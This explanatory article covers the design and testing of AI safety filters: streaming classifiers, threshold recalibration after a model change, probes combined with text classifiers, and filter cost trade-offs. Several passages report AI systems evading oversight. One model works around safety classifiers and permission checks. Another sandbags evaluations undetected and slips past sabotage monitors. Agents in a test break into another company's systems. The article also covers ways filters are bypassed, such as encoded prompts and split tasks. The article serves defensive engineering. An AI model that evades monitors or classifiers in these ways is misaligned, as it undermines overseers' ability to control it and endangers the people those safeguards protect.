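Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7 with one protecting Claude Opus 4. They treated the choice of generating model as a minor factor because they considered robustness to depend largely on the classifier.

This is plausible for deliberate attacks. Once an attacker can get past the generating model's own refusals, the classifier is the main obstacle left, and it is about as hard to get past in front of either model. But Cunningham and colleagues didn't test the assumption by putting one classifier in front of both models. Both models also come from the same developer. The claim concerns successful attacks and doesn't cover mistaken flags on ordinary answers.

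### Tokenizers and streaming filters

A filter that reads complete answers never handles the generating model's tokens, but tokens can cause problems in both live use and training for a filter that checks an answer during generation.

In live use, the software has to turn the generating model's tokens back into text, which the filter then splits with its own tokenizer. A token sometimes contains only part of a character, so the software must wait until it can decode the whole character. A later token can also change how the filter splits the last word, and the filter then has to redo its most recent computations. Neither problem arises if the two models share a tokenizer.

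A team that rebuilds its filter on a model with a different tokenizer can't reuse training labels that refer to token positions as they are. Suppose a dataset marks an answer as unsafe from its third token, and the answer begins "Push the needle". One tokenizer produces "Push", "the" and "needle", so the unsafe label starts at "needle". Another produces "P", "ush", "the", "need" and "le", so the same label starts at "the".

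*Predict, Don't React* describes a filter called StreamGuard that avoids this by attaching each label to decoded text. The label belongs to the words "Push the needle", however a tokenizer divides them. It is also a forecast. For each partial answer, the researchers had language models write *M* possible continuations and used Qwen3Guard to score each completed answer between 0 and 1. The label is the average score:

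*v* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_M) / *M*

Each label is the average score of 16 continuations, four from each of two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models. If 12 score 1 and the rest score 0, the label is 0.75. A harmless opening such as "The" gets a low label even if the answer it came from was harmful, because most of its continuations are safe.

The researchers then used these text labels to train filters built on Gemma and Qwen models. The table compares them with a Llama filter trained on labels at its own token positions. "Stopped in time" is the share of 813 unsafe answers that the filter flagged before the end of the annotated unsafe sentence. The last column is the share of harmless answers that the filter flagged on a test full of safe text that sounds dangerous.

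| StreamGuard built on | F1, prompts | F1, answers | Stopped in time | Never flagged | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 86.4% | 80.2% | 92.9% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 85.1% | 81.3% | 92.3% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3, 0.3B | 79.9% | 75.3% | 91.3% | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 85.8% | 80.1% | 92.3% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 82.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 4.7% | 7.2% |

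The 1-billion-parameter Gemma filter did about as well as the Llama one, so the labels still worked with a different tokenizer. The smallest Gemma filter was clearly worse, but it has less than a third of the parameters. These results show that a team can rebuild a streaming filter on another family's model without new labels. They don't show how well an existing filter works on a new generating model, since the tests used fixed collections of answers.

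StreamGuard's labels also depend on which models write the continuations. An 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of unsafe answers in time when the continuations came from Llama 3 8B alone, 85.9% when they came from Qwen2.5-7B alone, and 92.6% when they came from the mixture of four models. The mixture gave the best average F1 on answers. StreamGuard's forecast of what usually comes next may be wrong for a particular assistant. If the company's new model often begins with a dangerous-sounding sentence and then turns it into a warning, StreamGuard might stop answers that would have been harmless.

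### Testing the filter and resetting its threshold

The homework company can check its filter before switching any users to the new model. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the filter scores each answer from 0 to 1 and blocks answers that score above 0.80. That threshold gave a 0.1% false-positive rate on the old model's answers.

The company first runs a fixed test set of saved exchanges, including the old model's answers, through the new system. The filter should return the same scores as before, apart from small rounding differences. Any larger difference points to a fault in the connection, such as a missing question or a stray chat marker. With a probe, such differences would be normal. The company then gives the saved prompts to the new model and has people label its answers.

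The next step measures how often the filter flags harmless answers. The new model answers 50,000 recent user prompts, but users don't see the answers. The filter flags 203 of them. Reviewers read only those 203 and find 3 real violations, so the other 200 flags are mistakes, or 0.4% of all the answers. On a service with a million answers a day, the old threshold would wrongly block about 4,000 a day instead of 1,000.

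The prompts should come from the company's own service. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term *calibration transfer* for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate on different harmless traffic, and warns that public instruction datasets can differ a lot from what real users write. In an extreme example from *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), the threshold of a text-similarity filter produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from either of two models. On new request templates and source formats, the filter flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

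A smaller sample can give an early warning. Shire and Kim propose a check for probes that needs only the mean and standard deviation of harmless scores before and after an update. It assumes the scores are normally distributed and calculates how many should exceed the old threshold. The company could do the same for its text filter, using fresh answers from the new model. Under this assumption, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations in the mean raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.4%, and a thousand answers are enough to detect such a shift. But text filter scores often cluster near 0 and 1, where the normal assumption fails, so the company should still count flags in the large sample before launch.

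To return to flagging 0.1% of harmless answers, the company sets the threshold so that 50 of the 50,000 harmless answers score above it. In this example, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.92. A count of 50 typically varies by about seven through chance, so the company should confirm the new rate on a second sample.

A higher threshold always risks missing more violations, and the additional misses may mostly involve one rule. The company therefore compares recall for each rule, using 200 labelled violations of that rule from each model.

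| Rule broken | Old model, threshold 0.80 | New model, threshold 0.80 | New model, threshold 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging dangerous stunts | 90% | 91% | 86% |
| Instructions for procedures at home | 88% | 84% | 62% |
| Warnings that include steps to copy | 80% | 78% | 71% |
| Average | 86% | 84% | 73% |

The filter recognises the new model's violations almost as well as the old one's when the threshold stays at 0.80. Most of the loss in detection comes from raising the threshold, and detection drops most for the rule on home procedures. If the service has 100 violations a day, spread evenly over the three rules, the new threshold prevents 3,000 mistaken blocks a day but lets through 11 more violations.

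The company could avoid that trade-off by sending answers that score between 0.80 and 0.92 to a slower check, which would receive about 3,000 answers a day. If that check correctly judges 90% of the harmless answers and 90% of the harmful ones, the system catches about 83 of the 100 violations with a false-positive rate of 0.13%. The company should also read the answers that were flagged by mistake. If many are long safety warnings about piercing, a clearer borderline example in the policy might prevent those flags without changing the threshold.

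Finding 200 violations of each rule can be hard when the new model rarely breaks the rules. Wu and colleagues got unsafe text from models edited to stop refusing, and Alibaba used models without safety training to write some of Qwen3Guard's examples. Such answers may not resemble the violations the company's own assistant would commit, so the company should keep any real violations it finds and report recall on them separately.

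Some filters have no threshold that a team can usefully adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a filter that reasons before its verdict were pinned at 0 or 1. With false positives limited to 1%, that filter kept only about a tenth of its recall. A filter that gave its label directly had usable scores. A team whose filter has pinned scores has to reduce mistaken flags by changing the policy, adding a second check or replacing the filter.

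Another adjustment, *temperature scaling*, takes little compute but doesn't solve this problem. It divides the filter's raw scores by a constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' tests on answers, it reduced Llama Guard 3's average calibration error from 24.0% to 22.0%, but raised that of another filter, MD-Judge, from 11.4% to 14.5%. When a filter classifies text as either "safe" or "unsafe", temperature scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't improve recall at a given false-positive rate.

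If recall is poor even at the old threshold, the company may need to retrain the filter on the new model's answers. It should then watch the balance of safe and unsafe examples in the training data, because Alibaba found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made its filter reclassify some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. Retraining changes the scores again, so the company has to repeat the sampling and set another threshold.

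## Choosing a separate layer, an internal check, or both

After moving from Llama to Qwen, the homework company can keep its enforcement model with a new threshold, but it has to replace its probe. Dropping the probe and filtering only text would make the next change of model easier, but it would take more compute and might miss attacks that a probe catches.

### The case for a separate layer

With a separate layer, a team can change what it blocks without retraining the generating model. Anthropic did this in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all users. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and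 restored access on 1 July. Anthropic mentions no change to Fable 5 itself.

The new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The gap it closed was fairly narrow, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. The episode is good evidence that a team can fix one known bypass in a few weeks, but weaker evidence that it could do the same for a bypass that works on every kind of request.

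A separate layer can also serve several models. Suppose a company runs five generating models under four policies. With text filters, it needs one enforcement model and four policy documents. With probes, it may need 20, one for each policy on each model, and each new generating model adds four more. The company still has to check the text filter's thresholds on every model's answers, so sharing a filter saves more work in building than in testing.

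Outsiders can test a separate filter on its own if the developer releases the weights. The independent tests of gpt-oss-safeguard described earlier needed only the published model. When a complete assistant declines a request, a tester often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter intervened. Outside testing of closed systems depends on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and considered them extraordinarily strong, but it gives no figures.

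A company that rents a model through an interface that returns only text can't build a probe on the model's internal representations, so a separate layer is its only option.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers have long separated the component that enforces rules from the programs it controls. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson called such a component a *reference monitor*. He set three requirements, all of them hard for a learned classifier to meet: programs can't bypass the monitor, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

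Even when software normally sends every exchange through a filter, operators can turn the filter off. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards as part of the test procedure. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, based on later tests, it believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

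Even if a team protects the enforcement model's weights, attackers can also tamper with its decisions by putting instructions in the text it reads. The generating model may also find ways around the filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases and a related problem with permissions made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored.

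Nobody can completely analyse a classifier with billions of parameters, so teams have to rely on error rates measured on samples. A linear probe has far fewer weights, but its input comes from the generating model, which is no easier to analyse.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gives a longer list of principles, and several of them apply to filters:

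- *Fail-safe defaults* means refusing access unless a rule permits it. Most filters do the opposite and release whatever they don't flag. Anthropic moved closer to this principle with Fable 5 by deliberately blocking many requests that were probably harmless, so that a request on a sensitive topic had to look clearly safe to get through.
- *Open design* means that protection shouldn't depend on keeping the mechanism secret. Anthropic publishes a list of the harms that Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. Publishing a classifier's weights is riskier, because attackers can then test prompts in private until one gets through.
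- *Separation of privilege* means requiring two independent approvals, like two keys for a safe. A cascade usually releases an exchange as soon as its first filter passes it, so one mistake is enough to let a violation through.
- *Least common mechanism* means limiting what many users share. An enforcement model that serves five assistants saves work, but an attack that gets past it may work on all five.

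A separate filter has the structure of a reference monitor but not its guarantees. That structure is still useful because it gives the team one place to record verdicts, change rules and check that every exchange passes through the filter.

### The case against relying on it alone

A text filter requires extra computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. Smaller filters use less compute but may be worse at interpreting text than the model they check, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did very badly on answers to coded requests. Text checks can also delay the answer.

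A text filter can also only check what the generating model writes down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model, says that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Overall, though, OpenAI found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The test results are a reason to check more than written reasoning, but they don't show that a probe would have caught the same behaviour.

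A filter also doesn't change how the model behaves when the filter is off. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with decoy targets around the assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Training the model therefore provides protection that an outside layer can't replace.

### What the impossibility result rules out

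The gap in ability between filter and model also leads to a mathematical objection. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no fast prompt filter can work. Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

1. There are many different harmless prompts, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them. Otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.
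2. The filter's builders can send prompts to the generating model and study its answers, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's architecture and weights when it runs.
3. The filter runs much faster than the generating model.
4. *Time-lock puzzles* exist. These are messages that a sender can write quickly but that take a fixed amount of computation to read, even with many processors working at once. Cryptographers have plausible designs, but their security rests on unproven assumptions.

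Under these assumptions, for any varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model for which harmful prompts can be written so that no such filter can distinguish them from the harmless ones. Only the model has enough time to recover the hidden request.

Ball and colleagues extend this to models that cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. In that case, even a filter with more computing time than the model fails. Under further assumptions about text watermarks, a filter that rewrites prompts can fail too. The paper also shows that for any model, there is another model of similar speed, and a definition of harm, for which no efficient output filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's safe ones.

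These theorems rule out a general guarantee that a small outside filter will make every possible model safe. Ball and colleagues go further and conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model.

That conclusion is too strong as a guide to practice. The prompt theorem shows that a bad case exists, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem doesn't show that Qwen2.5-7B is such a model, or provide an estimate of how many real attacks a filter would stop. The theorem on answers applies only to harm that no efficient program can recognise. Ball and colleagues note that when harm is easy to recognise, filters on answers are trivial to build, at least in theory. For example, an answer in plain English to a request for piercing steps still contains the steps, even if the user disguised the request. In practice, earlier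 tests found many filters that miss recognisable harm.

Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. The gap also becomes less artificial as models become more capable. An assistant that can run programs might decode a message that its filter has no time to decode, and the user could ask for the answer to be encoded too.

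The theorems don't prove that internal checks work, either. A probe has one relevant advantage because it reads activations after the generating model has done much of the decoding. Experiments are needed to determine whether a linear rule can find the decoded request in those activations.

Much of the disagreement is about whether recognising harm is easier than producing it. Ball and colleagues criticise a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to guard powerful AI agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world but pursues no goals. They ask why anyone would use the agent at all if the guard has to be as intelligent. The homework company can answer that its enforcement model recognises piercing instructions without being able to teach chemistry. That answer is weaker for a long business plan or a new piece of software, where judging the consequences may be as hard as doing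 the work.

### Combining the probe with a text classifier

A team with access to activations can use both kinds of filter. Cunningham and colleagues tested pairs of filters on their fixed collection of attacks by averaging the two filters' raw scores. The probe and the text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 worked best together, letting through fewer attacks than either did alone and fewer than a pair of text classifiers that uses more compute.

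The reason seems to be that they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the filters ranked the same attempted attacks, and the probe's rankings agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than a smaller text classifier's did. Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of attacks and the system blocks whatever either one flags. Together they miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss exactly the same attacks. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to measure success, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. This effect is probably small, because equal weights worked almost as well for the best pair.

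In Anthropic's production design, the probe reads every exchange and passes on those above a threshold. For these, the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 2.2 − 1.35 = 0.85. Because the probe's score is part of the final score, drift after a model update affects both which exchanges go to the classifier and which ones the system blocks. If drift raised every probe score by 1, every final score would rise by 0.55.

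In December 2025, Anthropic ran this design on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored traffic without acting on it. The table compares it with the text-only cascade described earlier. Compute is shown relative to Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, with that pair's compute set to 100.

| | Text-only cascade | Probe and text classifier |
|---|---|---|
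| Relative compute | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Traffic passed to the second stage | about 10% | about 5.5% |
| Production queries refused | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 5 | 1 |
| Red-team queries | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.00878 | 0.00505 |

The saving in compute is large, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. At the text-only cascade's rate, testers would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about half the time by chance. The safer conclusion is that the combined system was no worse. In an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found no attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

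The combined system also refused 140 more queries per million. The two systems protected different Claude models, so some of that difference may come from differences in traffic. Even so, the higher rate is a reason not to assume that adding a probe reduces mistaken refusals.

Google got a similar benefit from a different arrangement. Kramár and colleagues use the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and send only the prompts in between to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either filter alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide. In Google's design, a high probe score is enough to block a prompt, while Anthropic's design always runs the text classifier before blocking. Anthropic's approach seems better suited to a probe that often flags harmless requests.

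### The cost of losing the probe

If Anthropic changed the generating model and its probe stopped working, it could return to the text-only cascade until it had fitted a new one. The compute for filtering would then rise by a factor of

27.8 / 3.5 ≈ 7.9

or roughly eight. This assumes that the small text classifier is still available. Without it, the larger one would have to read everything. Cunningham and colleagues' figures put that at about 50 on the same scale, or 14 times the cost of the combined system.

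The eightfold increase applies to the filter's compute, which is only part of the total. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 23% compute overhead for the original version of Anthropic's classifiers. If the older pair in the table costs about the same, the text-only cascade adds

0.278 × 23% ≈ 6.4%

to the cost of running the generating model, and the combined system adds about 0.8%. A service that spends $100,000 a month on generation would pay $6,400 for the text-only cascade and $800 for the combined system. Two weeks without the probe would cost about $2,600 extra. For many companies that is a tolerable price for changing models.

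Besides affecting compute, losing the probe removes the combined score, so the team needs a text-only threshold that it has already tested. The team also loses the benefit of two filters that make different errors. It can often avoid going without a probe by fitting the new one before launch.

A partly working probe might also help, since the combined system's compute use depends mostly on how much traffic the probe passes on. If the probe sent 20% of exchanges to the larger classifier, compute use would be about 10 on Anthropic's scale, still far below 27.8. But the probe also has to pass on the violations, and the translated probes described earlier missed too many for a company to rely on one to select what goes to the text classifier.

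Fitting a probe also takes staff time. It pays for itself when

*s* × *G* × *m* > *C*

where *G* is the monthly cost of generation, *s* is the share of that cost the probe saves, *m* is the number of months before the next model change, and *C* is the cost of fitting and testing the probe. With Anthropic's figures, *s* is about 0.056. If *C* is $20,000 and the model changes every three months, *G* has to exceed about $119,000 a month. If the model changes once a year, about $30,000 is enough.

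The result depends heavily on *s*. Suppose the homework company spends $5,000 a month on generation. At Anthropic's ratio, a probe would save $280 a month and take about six years to pay for itself. But Anthropic's text filters are small compared with the models they guard. If the company's enforcement model costs as much to run as its assistant, and a probe passes only 5.5% of traffic to it, the probe saves about $4,700 a month and pays for itself in just over four months. The company should measure what its text filter costs before deciding.

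### One model under different safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable is available to the public, while Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic describes two stages of protection against cyber misuse in Fable 5.1. A probe checks all traffic and forwards anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The results from the probe and the language model together determine whether the conversation is blocked. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead.

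With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on a test based on the Firefox browser. The safeguards on Fable 5.1 triggered consistently across all of Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, so Anthropic considers the model's performance on these tasks nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. Almost all of the difference between the two products therefore depends on the filter working.

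OpenAI also gives different users different access to GPT-6 Astra, but it puts more of the protection inside the model. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says it trained Astra to follow a stricter boundary for accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Better refusals leave less for the filters to catch. If a filter stopped 90% of the requests that each model doesn't refuse, 0.85% of all requests in these tests would get through with Astra and 4.1% with Sol. The real figures could be higher, because a prompt that gets past the model's training may also be harder for a filter to recognise.

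The table shows where the main safeguards sit and what a developer would probably have to do with each after changing the generating model.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1: probe on all traffic | Outside the weights, but reads activations | Fit again |
| Fable 5.1: language-model classifier | Separate model | Keep, then test and reset the threshold |
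| Fable 5.1: fallback to Opus 4.8 | Routing software | Keep |
| Astra: refusals and the stricter boundary for risky accounts | Model's weights | Train again |
| Astra: activation classifiers, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 | Outside the weights, but read activations | Fit again |
| Astra: monitoring of reasoning and actions | Separate classifiers | Keep, then test on the new model's reasoning |
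| Astra: limits on who can do advanced cyber work | Account permissions | Keep |

A probe that is easy to switch off can still be hard to transfer to another model. Anthropic can use the same probe for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different rules about what to block, because the two models have identical weights. Its next model may need a new probe.

A system prompt, the instructions a service puts before each conversation, is another safeguard that is easy to move between models, though a new model may not follow it as well. Without the production filters, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.7% of harmful requests through the programming interface, and to 99.5% on Anthropic's chat site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. It refused 0.34% of harmless requests on the chat site, compared with zero through the programming interface.

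Neither text filters nor probes are likely to stop users from splitting a harmful task into requests that are individually acceptable. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known software attacks and never got a complete exploit from it alone. But in ten sessions they split the task this way, and in four of those they produced a working exploit with help from a weaker model. A filter that judges one exchange at a time would find no violation in such a session. OpenAI has extended its monitoring of high-risk users across conversations, which may help when all the requests come from one account.

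### Matching the design to the service

If the homework company rents its model, it should use an enforcement model on the question and answer together. If it runs its own model and expects to change it often, it should still start with an enforcement model, and add a probe only when the probe would save more than it costs to refit after each change. For more dangerous subjects, cost matters less, and the main reason to use both filters is that they make different errors.

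In the table, "high traffic" means enough traffic that the probe saves at least as much as it took to build before the model next changes. "Severe harm" means that a single missed violation could do serious damage, for example by helping someone make weapons.

| Access to activations | Model changes | Traffic | Harm from a missed violation | Suggested design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any frequency | Low | Limited | One enforcement model on the whole exchange |
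| No | Any frequency | High | Limited | Text-only cascade |
| No | Any frequency | Any | Severe | Strong enforcement model on every exchange, with account checks; choose a provider that runs its own internal checks |
| Yes | Often | Low | Limited | One enforcement model on the whole exchange |
| Yes | Rarely | Low, with little compute to spare | Limited | Probe alone, if its tested error rates are acceptable |
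| Yes | Rarely | High | Limited | Probe on all traffic, with an enforcement model for flagged exchanges |
| Yes | Often | High | Limited | The same combination, with a tested text-only cascade ready for each model change |
| Yes | Any frequency | Any | Severe | Both filters, a model trained to refuse, and account checks; if the probe isn't ready, run the enforcement model on every exchange |
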